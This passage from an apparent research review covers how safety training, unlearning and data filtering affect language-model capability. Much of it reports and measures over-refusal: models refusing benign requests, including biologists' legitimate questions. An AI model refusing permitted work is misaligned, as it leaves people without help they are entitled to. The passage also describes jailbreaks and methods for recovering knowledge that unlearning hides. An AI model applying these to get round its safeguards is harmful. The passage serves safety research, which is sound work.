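The other two models, which Huang and colleagues tested only on GPQA, each lost about 15 points after training on direct refusals. With reasoned refusals, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only one point, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost 8 points with reasoned refusals, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

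The two datasets left the models at such different levels of safety that these figures don't show which dataset is more efficient. Canale proposes a fairer measure, the capability a model loses in reaching a fixed safety target. Some of the drop in accuracy may also not reflect a loss of skill. Every direct refusal taught the model to think for one line and then decline. A model that did the same with a maths problem would get it wrong even if it still knew how to solve it. Huang and colleagues didn't measure how often their models refused benign requests.

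Huang and colleagues trained only on safety examples, so their training also left out the remedy from 2022. They acknowledge that their results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's account of its R1 model describes a stage of reinforcement learning that trains harmlessness and reasoning together.

### Whether the tax comes from safety or from the recipe

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But later experiments found that equally safe versions of a model lost very different amounts of accuracy depending on how they were trained, which suggests that safety itself doesn't cause the loss.

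Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the same direct refusals but restricted how the parameters could change. Their method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each large parameter matrix W and adds a correction BA, where B and A are much thinner matrices. At rank 1, the most restricted case, B is a single column and A a single row. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million adjustable numbers, but its rank-1 correction has only 8,192. Rank-1 corrections made models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters about as safe as full training did, and the models kept most of their reasoning ability. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that refusing is a simple behaviour that needs only a small change, and that full training makes many unnecessary changes. The method didn't work on an ordinary instruction-following model, so it may work only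 on reasoning models.

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of capability to safety examples that usually come from a different model. Training on these examples, they argue, pulls the target model away from its own way of writing and reasoning. They had the target model reword each example before training, and kept the original when the new version was rambling or included comments on the instructions. With 600 examples, rewording all of them instead of none raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%.

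*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with reinforcement learning. GPT-4o graded whether the model's reasoning checked the request for harm, whether the whole response was free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and the answer agreed, and whether the answer was useful. The training also included mathematics, coding and other tasks, which reuses the idea behind Ouyang's remedy.

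They added a rule for conflicts between the two kinds of practice. Let g_s be the change in parameters that safety practice calls for, and g_r the change that reasoning practice calls for. If the product g_s · g_r is negative, the safety change would harm reasoning, so the rule replaces it with

g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) g_r.

With two parameters, g_s = (3, −2) and g_r = (0, 1), the dot product is −2 and the corrected change is (3, 0). The correction keeps the part of the safety change that doesn't conflict with reasoning. This protection is approximate because it holds only for small steps, and it covers only the skills in the practice data.

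The table gives average scores from both 2026 studies. They used different tests, so the comparison is fair only within a study.

| Study and model | Safety training | General score before | General score after | Safety score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, s1.1-7B | Direct refusals | 57.8 | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| | Direct refusals, reworded | 57.8 | 48.7 | 96.3 |
| Same study, s1.1-32B | Direct refusals | 68.4 | 47.0 | 97.0 |
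| | Direct refusals, reworded | 68.4 | 60.1 | 93.9 |
| Sun and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reinforcement learning with one safety reward | 65.5 | 61.8 | 78.7 |
| | SAVeR² | 65.5 | 64.8 | 92.8 |

Rewording the training examples reduced the capability loss from 39 points to 9 in the smaller model and from 21 to 8 in the larger one, but it also made the models somewhat less safe. The larger model responded safely to 82.0% of a set of jailbreak prompts after training on the reworded examples, compared with 91.6% after training on the originals. Xie and colleagues got a better result by combining rewording with a form of LoRA, which left the smaller model with no measurable loss and a safety score of 98.7. Their comparison run, which used LoRA with the original examples, is hard to interpret. Five of its eight scores are identical to the untrained model's, so the run may have changed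 almost nothing.

SAVeR² left average general scores almost unchanged, and its 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models gained slightly. But the 7-billion-parameter model lost 6 points on one of the two coding tests. The rule for conflicts made only a modest difference. Without it, that model scored another 2.5 points lower on MATH500 and 1.2 lower on the same coding test.

Xie and Sun both used STAR-1, a dataset of refusals reasoned from written policies. Fine-tuning on it lowered the score of Xie's 7-billion-parameter model by 17 points and Sun's by only 4. The models, tests and training settings all differed, but a loss caused by safety itself should not vary this much.

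Most of the capability loss in these experiments therefore seems to come from the training recipe, though a small part may be harder to avoid. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compares two directions in the internal activity of 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, one that separates correct from incorrect reasoning and one associated with refusal. The two pointed slightly against each other through most of the network, with an average cosine of about 0.13 in magnitude, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 complete opposition. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

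### From small models to frontier models

Academics can run experiments on open-weight models that they can't run on frontier models, such as training the same network on two datasets and comparing the results. These studies are good evidence that crude refusal training can greatly reduce a model's capability, and that better training can avoid most of the loss. They are poor evidence of how much capability the leading developers' models lose, because most of the studies train a finished model on about a thousand refusals, while a large developer trains refusals alongside many other skills and can change the mixture if scores start to fall.

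The safety tests were also fairly easy. Xue and Mirzasoleiman left out jailbreaks, and a model that must resist skilled attackers may need a larger change than one that only has to refuse direct harmful requests. Results may also differ with model size, because some trends reverse as models grow. Sun and colleagues did train the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 86.6% to 85.3%. This suggests that the model kept most of its knowledge, but MMLU is a poor measure of long chains of reasoning, where Huang and colleagues found the damage.

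Frontier developers could measure more directly how much refusal training reduces capability. Anthropic, for example, makes a "helpful-only" version of its models, without safeguards, for some of its safety tests. Comparing that version with the finished model on the same general benchmarks would give a reasonable estimate.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk et al., 2023) measures over-refusal with 250 handwritten requests that look harmful but aren't, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?" and a question about building a weapon in the game Minecraft. It also includes 200 similar but unsafe requests, since a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe requests and partly refused another 22%. GPT-4 fully refused 6%. Röttger and colleagues think the models were reacting to individual words.

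Llama 2's results also show that over-refusal can arise without any alignment tax. When Röttger and colleagues removed the instructions that Meta had put in front of every conversation, full refusals fell from 38% to 14%. Those instructions changed no parameters, so they can't have damaged the model's skills.

XSTest soon became too easy for newer models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of test requests. One model wrote harmful requests and reworded them into harmless ones, and three others voted on whether the results were safe. This produced 80,000 requests, along with a hard set of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests usually also refused more of the hard safe ones (rank correlation 0.89).

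The refusal rates themselves are less informative. Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of the hard set and GPT-4o refused 7%, but Cui and colleagues had chosen those requests because models refused them. Some may actually be harmful. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the requests that pass the vote are harmful, or about 1,400 of the 80,000, and selecting for refusals would tend to concentrate them in the hard set.

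A correlation across models doesn't mean each developer faces the same trade-off. Instructing GPT-3.5 Turbo to be safe raised its refusal rate by about 35 percentage points on harmful requests and 55 on safe ones. The same instruction raised Mistral Large's refusal rate by about 20 points on harmful requests but only 10 on safe ones. Some models also improved on one measure without getting worse on the other. The GPT-4 models refused many more harmful requests than the last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, while refusing about as few safe ones.

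Reducing the alignment tax doesn't necessarily reduce over-refusal. SAVeR² almost eliminated the tax in its 7-billion-parameter model, but the model refused 48% of benign requests, up from 5% before safety training. The two results appear in separate tables, but matching safety scores indicate that they come from the same version. Adding benign requests to the training brought refusals down only to 22%. Of the three unmodified datasets that Xie and colleagues tried, STAR-1 did the least damage to reasoning, but the model trained on it complied with only 49% of the safe requests in XSTest. R1-ACT, which includes benign examples, reduced accuracy more than twice as much but left compliance at 81%.

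These benign examples teach a model where the boundary lies, which a dataset of refusals alone can't do. But better training examples can't help with grey-zone requests, because both legitimate users and criminals make them and a refusal turns both away.

### From refusals to safe completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of a question about the battery and wiring needed to ignite a firework charge from 25 metres away. OpenAI's o3, a refusal-trained model, gave full specifications when the question was in neutral technical language but refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious, although it asked for the same information. In August 2025 OpenAI changed its training so that its models would partly answer such requests.

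The reward in safe-completion training is based on the model's answer instead of the user's apparent intent. One grader scores the answer's safety, s, from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness, h, and the reward is h × s. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full answer has h = 1 and s = 0, a flat refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and an overview without operational detail has h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview. Suggesting a safer alternative also counts as help.

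Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one to refuse unsafe requests and one to give safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests and slightly more helpful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, it was equally safe and about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. Human reviewers who compared answers to 2,000 prompts found it more helpful 53% of the time and less helpful 30%. They rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the other model. Both models had the same amount of safety training, so the experiment doesn't measure how much capability is lost to safety training.

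Part of the gain in helpfulness comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal 1 point and a refusal with general safety advice 2. The largest improvement, more than a point, was on malicious requests, where a good answer is mostly a better refusal. The improvement was small on dual-use requests, which are the more important test. Legitimate users may even get less help than before. GPT-5, which had the new training, answered the neutral firework question with standards to consult and an offer to draft a checklist for suppliers, but no numbers. A test that counts only refusals could miss that loss. Still, safe completions let a developer withhold the most dangerous details without ending the conversation, and the model's mistakes tend to be less serious. Among unsafe answers to the biology prompts, graders rated 15% of GPT-5's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 43% of o3's.

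### Refusals of benign requests in 2026

Over-refusal of straightforward requests has become rare in some of the newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that the model refused 0.09% of benign requests on sensitive subjects through the developer interface and 0.47% on the Claude.ai website, where it has additional instructions. The requests covered 16 policy areas and seven languages. The additional instructions also raised the share of harmful requests handled safely from 96.3% to 98.5%.

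Among other Claude models in the same tests, safer handling of harmful requests didn't always come with more refusals of benign ones. Through the developer interface, Claude Fable 5 handled more harmful requests safely than Opus 5 and refused fewer benign ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the older Opus 4.8 on both measures. Anthropic ran these tests without some of the safeguards it uses in its products, so the figures don't include mistaken blocks by a misuse classifier.

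These figures are also averages over requests that Anthropic considers clearly benign. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on prompts about biological research, and three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate requests. GPT-5.5 refused 58% of the benign prompts but only 52% of the borderline ones, so its refusals didn't simply increase with risk. Some of these refusals may come from filters around the models instead of refusal training, but either way a biologist doesn't get the answer they need.

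## Removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model

Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge that refusal training leaves in place. Researchers first developed it for privacy, to erase particular records from a trained model without training a new one. Erasing a dangerous subject is harder because nobody can list every fact that belongs to it. The developer has only a sample of texts on the subject but must also remove knowledge that the sample doesn't cover.

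### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method for removing dangerous knowledge, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for the token, called its activations, which the next layer takes as input. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations for text on the dangerous subject and its usual activations for all other text.

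The developer needs a forget set of dangerous text and a retain set of harmless text. Li and colleagues used biology papers and passages about hacking from the code-sharing site GitHub as forget sets, and Wikipedia articles as the retain set. They also kept an unchanged copy of the model for comparison. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce

L = L_forget + α L_retain

- L_forget is the average of |h − cu|² over the tokens in the forget set. Here h is the token's activations at one chosen layer, u is a random direction of length 1, and c sets how far to go in that direction. Reducing this term moves the activations for all dangerous text towards the same arbitrary point, cu.
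- L_retain is the average of |h − h₀|² over the tokens in the retain set, where h₀ is what the unchanged copy produces for the same token. Reducing this term keeps the model's processing of harmless text as it was.
- α sets how much the retain term counts relative to the forget term.

In an invented example where each token has only two activations, u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 5, so the arbitrary point is (3, 4). A dangerous token with activations (1, 2) has a forget loss of 2² + 2² = 8. If training shifts a harmless token's activations by 0.1, the retain loss is 0.01, which is then multiplied by α. Li and colleagues set α to 1,200 for the smallest model they used, so this shift would add 12 to the total loss, more than the 8 that training could remove by moving the dangerous token all the way to the arbitrary point.

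With a large c, the activations for dangerous text become much larger than normal, and later layers can't process them well. An earlier version of the method steered activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding. Li and colleagues then found that the method worked because of the size of the activations, whatever their direction, so they switched to a random direction.

RMU changes few of the model's parameters. Li and colleagues calculated the loss at a single early layer, such as layer 7, and trained only that layer and the two before it. Within those three layers, they changed only the feed-forward blocks, where they think a model encodes knowledge.

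### What RMU removed, and what went with it

To measure the effect of unlearning, Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-option questions that cost over $200,000 to develop. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Publishing questions about the most dangerous information would help attackers, so the experts who wrote WMDP asked about the precursors, neighbours and components of that information. They also withheld 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive. A model's scores on the withheld and public questions were close both before and after unlearning, which is some evidence that the public questions work as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge.

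The table gives accuracy before and after RMU for three open-weight models from 2023. Li and colleagues applied RMU to biology and cybersecurity together. Guessing would give an accuracy of 25%.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
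| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

By the overall MMLU score, this was a very favourable trade-off. Three older unlearning methods lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by between 7 and 17 points and removed less of the dangerous knowledge. But two of the three models fell to chance level on virology, and all three lost about 20 points or more on computer security. MMLU's virology questions are introductory, so a medical student would notice the difference. The drop in virology barely changes the overall score because MMLU covers 57 subjects.

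Li and colleagues attribute the damage partly to the retain set, because Wikipedia articles on assorted subjects give the training little information about where ordinary virology ends and weapons research begins. They had also collected harmless biology and computing texts, but RMU worked less well with them, because training on similar material taught the model some of the knowledge it was supposed to lose. They didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the loss of general capability.

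Later studies found the same pattern elsewhere. In *PreUnlearn* (2026), damage was greatest on the forget set, smaller on other knowledge in the same field, and smallest, though still present, in distant fields. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that performance fell most on the harmless examples closest to the forget set in the model's internal representations. Removing a narrow subject can do much less damage to other knowledge. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports a method that lowered a Llama model's accuracy on questions about the Challenger disaster from 100% to 0%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.0 to 57.8. Very little else that a model knows depends on the Challenger disaster, whereas a lot of medicine depends on virology.

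Methods have improved since RMU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) describes one tested on two small models. The models scored lower on WMDP biology and cybersecurity than they did with RMU, and slightly higher on MMLU.

### Losing the harmful use of a concept

WMDP's questions on dangerous knowledge are unrelated to MMLU's questions on harmless knowledge. A model could therefore forget everything about encryption, for example, and still do well on both if few MMLU questions concerned it. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) tested whether a model can lose the harmful use of a concept and keep the benign one. Its benchmark has 2,583 pairs of texts on 68 concepts, including cybersecurity, social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or information) and disinformation. The harmful text in each pair came from an existing dataset of GPT-3.5 outputs, and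 GPT-5 wrote a harmless text on the same concept.

Kale and Harris first trained each model on both halves of the pairs, then applied an unlearning method to the harmful half. GPT-5.4 graded the answers to new questions for harmfulness and helpfulness. The separation score is the average helpfulness of answers to benign questions minus the average harmfulness of answers to harmful ones. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

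| Version of the model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on benign half and refusals only | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained on benign half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at predicting the harmful text, removed nearly all of the model's harmful capability but also most of its helpful capability. RMU did best of the four unlearning methods on this model, but its separation was only half that of a model never trained on the harmful text. RMU's separation increased with model size, from 0.26 in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to 0.37 in one with 7 billion and 0.53 in one with 32 billion.

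Refusal training also beat every unlearning method, but the comparison favours it because the refusal-trained model never learned the harmful answers. That model's lower helpfulness suggests that it also refused some harmless requests. Kale and Harris measured what the models wrote, so a high separation score doesn't mean that a model lacks the harmful knowledge.

No group of concepts was consistently hard to separate. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on the smallest Qwen model, and among the three worst for all four on Llama. So a developer can't assume that a concept that separates well in one model will separate well in another. The benchmark excludes inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism, so it covers fraud and disinformation better than catastrophic harm. Since different models wrote its two halves, the unlearning methods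 may have picked up on differences in style.

### Protecting the benign activations

If harmless and dangerous uses of a concept produce somewhat different activations, a developer could try to change only how the model handles the dangerous ones. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, does this in three steps:

1. Run harmless questions on dual-use concepts, taken from ConceptGuard, through the model and record the activations that enter each layer to be changed.
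2. Find the main directions of those activations, enough to account for 95% of their total squared size.
3. Train the model to get worse at predicting text about hacking, while preventing the changes from acting on anything in the protected directions.

For the last step, the columns of V are the protected directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The matrix P = I − VVᵀ removes the part of an activation that lies along them. Ronchetti replaces each proposed change to a layer, ΔW, with ΔWP. If an activation h lies entirely in the protected directions, Ph = 0, so the change has no effect on it. If activations have two numbers and the protected direction is (1, 0), P sets the first number to zero. A harmless activation of (4, 0) becomes (0, 0), so the change doesn't affect it. A dangerous one of (3, 2) becomes (0, 2), so the change can still act on the second number. SAVeR²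 uses similar geometry to protect reasoning.

Ronchetti expected that the protected directions might leave too little room for unlearning, but in the layers he changed they took up only about 8% of the available dimensions. He tested the method on four models with 3 or 4 billion parameters:

| Model | Harmful requests answered | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
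| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |

Qwen answered far fewer harmful requests but did almost as well as before on the WMDP questions. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers a model towards refusing and doesn't erase the facts. SmolLM's results support this, since it hardly ever refused before the training and the training didn't make it refuse. Only Granite lost much of its dangerous knowledge, and it lost twice as many points on MMLU. When Ronchetti protected more directions, Granite kept more of both its general and its dangerous knowledge.

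All four models still answered at least 99.6% of the harmless dual-use questions, but this figure measures how often they complied, not how good their answers were. Granite, for example, complied with 99.8% of them even though it had lost 20 points on MMLU. The mathematical guarantee covers only the directions that Ronchetti's sample of harmless questions used, and the subjects in MMLU may depend on others. He didn't run RMU on the same models, so his results don't show which method has the better trade-off.

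### Knowledge and toxic language

Researchers also use unlearning to reduce bad behaviour, such as writing abusive text. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau argue in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) that this is a different problem from removing knowledge. They tested both kinds of unlearning on four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. To remove knowledge, they used a variant of RMU that compares the direction of activations and ignores their size. When they applied the same objective to toxic language, it reduced toxicity by only 2–3%.

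They then trained a simple classifier at each of several layers to recognise toxic text from the activations. Each classifier gives a direction associated with toxicity, and these directions differed a good deal between layers, so an objective that works on one layer, as RMU's does, would miss most of them. Their second objective sums (hᵢ · dᵢ)² over nine layers, where hᵢ is the last token's activation at layer i and dᵢ is that layer's toxicity direction. Minimising this sum pushes the activations for toxic text toward being perpendicular to the toxicity direction at each of the nine layers. This cut toxicity by 6–24%, with a limited loss on MMLU.

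A developer therefore can't take success at removing one kind of harm as evidence about another. Results for RMU also don't carry over reliably between models. On a score that combines forgetting with retained ability, standard RMU raised Mistral-7B from 0.28 to 0.40 but changed the scores of the Llama, Qwen and Olmo models by no more than 0.01. Li and colleagues did much of their work on Zephyr, which is a version of Mistral. The best value of α varied widely between models, so some of these failures may come from poor settings. However, Atil and colleagues adjusted α automatically during training, and their own method for removing knowledge still scored zero on Llama.

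### Hidden and removed knowledge

A model that answers wrongly after unlearning may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have it in a form that its normal processing can't use. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives a precise test of the difference. Suppose the fact to be removed is that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Unlearning has removed it only if the final parameters would have been the same, apart from chance variation in training, had the year been 1949. Formally, the mutual information between the parameters and the year must be zero. If the parameters still depend on the year, the fact is hidden, and someone may be able to recover it.

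Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other methods, mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They concluded that the methods hid most of the knowledge from pretraining rather than removing it. Their main results include only settings in which the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on the material it was meant to keep, the settings that would look best on a retain-forget curve. They also found that unlearning may seem more durable when researchers teach the model facts just before trying to remove them, as Kale and Harris did.

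Developers often compress models before deploying them, and *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied forgetting in these compressed models. With some methods, part of the forgotten knowledge returned. Other methods had barely changed the model even before compression, and strengthening the forgetting often caused general ability to collapse. The paper's own method avoided these failures in its tests, but the models usually still scored well above chance on the dangerous questions.

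Li and colleagues had some evidence that RMU did more than hide knowledge. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned model's activations could barely identify the right answers. An automated jailbreak that succeeded in fewer than 50 steps on the original Yi-34B produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. But two failed attempts to recover the knowledge don't show that it is gone. Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU might obscure knowledge more than remove it, since it changes only three layers, and that it doesn't protect open-weight models.

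The small loss on MMLU is therefore hard to interpret. If RMU mostly hides knowledge, the drop of a point or two reflects the effect of hiding it, and removing it could lower the score more. RMU would then be closer to refusal training than its name suggests, because it would mainly restrict what the model says. The same caution applies to methods that intervene while the model runs, without changing its parameters. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that these preserve general capability but may leave the underlying representation intact. Models that never saw the dangerous material give a better estimate of how much capability is lost without it.

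Hiding knowledge instead of removing it can also hurt ordinary users more than attackers. Even if the model's general virology knowledge is also only hidden, a student with an ordinary question gets a useless answer, while a determined attacker may be able to recover what they need. Hiding makes more sense for a model behind a company's interface, where users can't alter the parameters. But it isn't secure there either, and Deeb and Roger cite later work that got harmful information out of models after RMU.

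### The limits of multiple-choice scores

Nearly all of these measurements depend on multiple-choice questions, which are a weak proxy for practical help. Li and colleagues note that a model with a high WMDP score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps needed to make a weapon. A low score is more reassuring, but only if the knowledge isn't hidden. Different measures can also give conflicting results. Judged only by its WMDP score, Ronchetti's Qwen model would seem almost unaffected by the training, while its refusals alone might suggest that the dangerous knowledge was gone. Neither result measures uplift. Multiple-choice tests are also a poor measure of how much help a virologist loses, since choosing between four answers is a small part of a virologist's work.

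Removing knowledge may also make it harder to restrict a model precisely. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model on hazardous answers under a special marker, alongside refusals, so that the answers don't appear in normal use. In experiments that varied the model's knowledge of the hazardous subject, models with more knowledge were better at refusing dangerous questions while answering related harmless ones. A model without this knowledge has less information for identifying dangerous questions. However, the knowledge remains in the model for anyone who finds a way to access it.

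Li and colleagues suggest instead giving the public the unlearned model and keeping the original for approved users, such as security professionals and virology researchers. The loss of knowledge in neighbouring subjects would then mainly affect people who need that knowledge but don't have approval.

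## Training a model without the dangerous material

Data filtering largely avoids the question of whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge or only hidden it, because the model can learn the subject only from documents that the filter missed. But filtering is expensive to study. Researchers can test an unlearning method on any published model, while a fair test of filtering requires training at least two new models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered.

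A filter can miss dangerous documents or remove harmless ones. Recall is the share of dangerous documents that the filter catches, and if it is low, the model still learns some of the dangerous knowledge. Precision is the share of removed documents that are dangerous, and if it is low, the filter throws away useful text.

### A filter for biothreat knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters to find out whether filtering could keep them ignorant of subjects close to biological weapons. The computing contract for the training runs cost $476,000. Their filter had two stages:

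1. A blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from about 15,000 papers on dual-use biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the web pages, went straight into the training data.
2. A small text classifier, which scored the remaining documents. The filter removed any that scored above a threshold.

Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computation needed to train one model. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist flagged. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with more science and question-and-answer text. They repeated some text in the filtered models' training data so that every model trained on the same amount.

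To measure dangerous knowledge, the researchers started from the multiple-choice biology questions in WMDP. They found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second test, in which the model never sees the options together and is scored on whether it rates the correct answer as most probable. Random guessing scores 25% on that test too.

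| Filter on web text | Filter on the final 50 billion tokens | Biothreat, multiple choice | Biothreat, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

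With the options hidden, all the filtered models scored close to chance. On the multiple-choice test they scored about 10 points above chance, so they either had some of the knowledge or had found other shortcuts. The strictest filter lowered the average score on general tests by half a point, and the other two raised it. Most of the rise came from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Each result comes from a single trained model, so small differences may be random.

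As with unlearning, the averages may hide damage to knowledge close to the target. O'Brien and colleagues also reported MMLU scores for two groups of subjects they wanted the model to keep, but both groups leave out virology and medical genetics because those overlap with the target.

The blocklist also flagged many harmless documents. It caught 98% of the dangerous documents in two test sets, but only 58% of what it flagged in one set and 44% in the other was dangerous. Both sets contained many difficult cases, so neither figure gives the blocklist's precision on ordinary web pages. A rough estimate comes from another version of the filter, which removed a document only if the classifier gave it at least an even chance of being dangerous. That version removed 0.94% of the web pages, while the blocklist alone removed 8.4%, or about 35 million pages. If the classifier was roughly right, about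 nine in ten of the pages the blocklist removed were harmless. The blocklist's terms included "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics", so many of those pages were probably ordinary medicine and biology. O'Brien and colleagues accept that losing so much text may affect a model in ways that benchmarks miss, but they expect better classifiers to solve the problem.

Models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on biological threats. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit-breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text, prevented this. However, an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract could defeat all of the defences.

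O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage may hardly need the model. That is a good reply when the passage contains the answer, as it did in their test, but it is weaker when an agent can search hundreds of papers and combine what it finds. The models they tested could not do this, but current models do it routinely.

They also tried to go beyond filtering by training models on false documents about biological threats. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the biothreat tests, perhaps because even false biology familiarised the models with the vocabulary.

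### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents has to keep or discard an entire article on hydroponics that mentions *E. coli* once. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, partly because GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had learned some French from phrases scattered through its English training documents.

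Rathi and Radford's models were too small to have dangerous skills, so the researchers chose medicine as the subject to remove and checked whether the models also lost knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. To label a sample of text, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many simpler features, and picked out 600 features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to label the rest of the training data.

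They used the labels in two ways. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never sees the token.

In models with 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens they filtered from 3% to 50%. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did. They then trained models of increasing size, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and expressed the loss of medical ability as a compute slowdown. This is the computation used to train the filtered model divided by the computation needed to train an unfiltered model that predicts medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal.

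The slowdowns are easier to understand as differences in model size. Rathi and Radford increased the training data in proportion to the number of parameters, so computation grew roughly with the square of model size. A slowdown of 30 therefore means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model handled medical text like an ordinary model √30 ≈ 5.5 times smaller, with about 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to a model 84 times smaller, with about 21 million. That is well below the smallest model in the series, so the 7,000 seems to depend on extending a trend line beyond the measured points, though the gap between the two methods is still very large.

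The largest filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores but had no visible effect on other sciences or on non-scientific subjects. On common health questions, a grading model rated the token-filtered models' answers as less correct by a factor of ten or more. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Others were fluent but false, which could be worse for a user than no answer.

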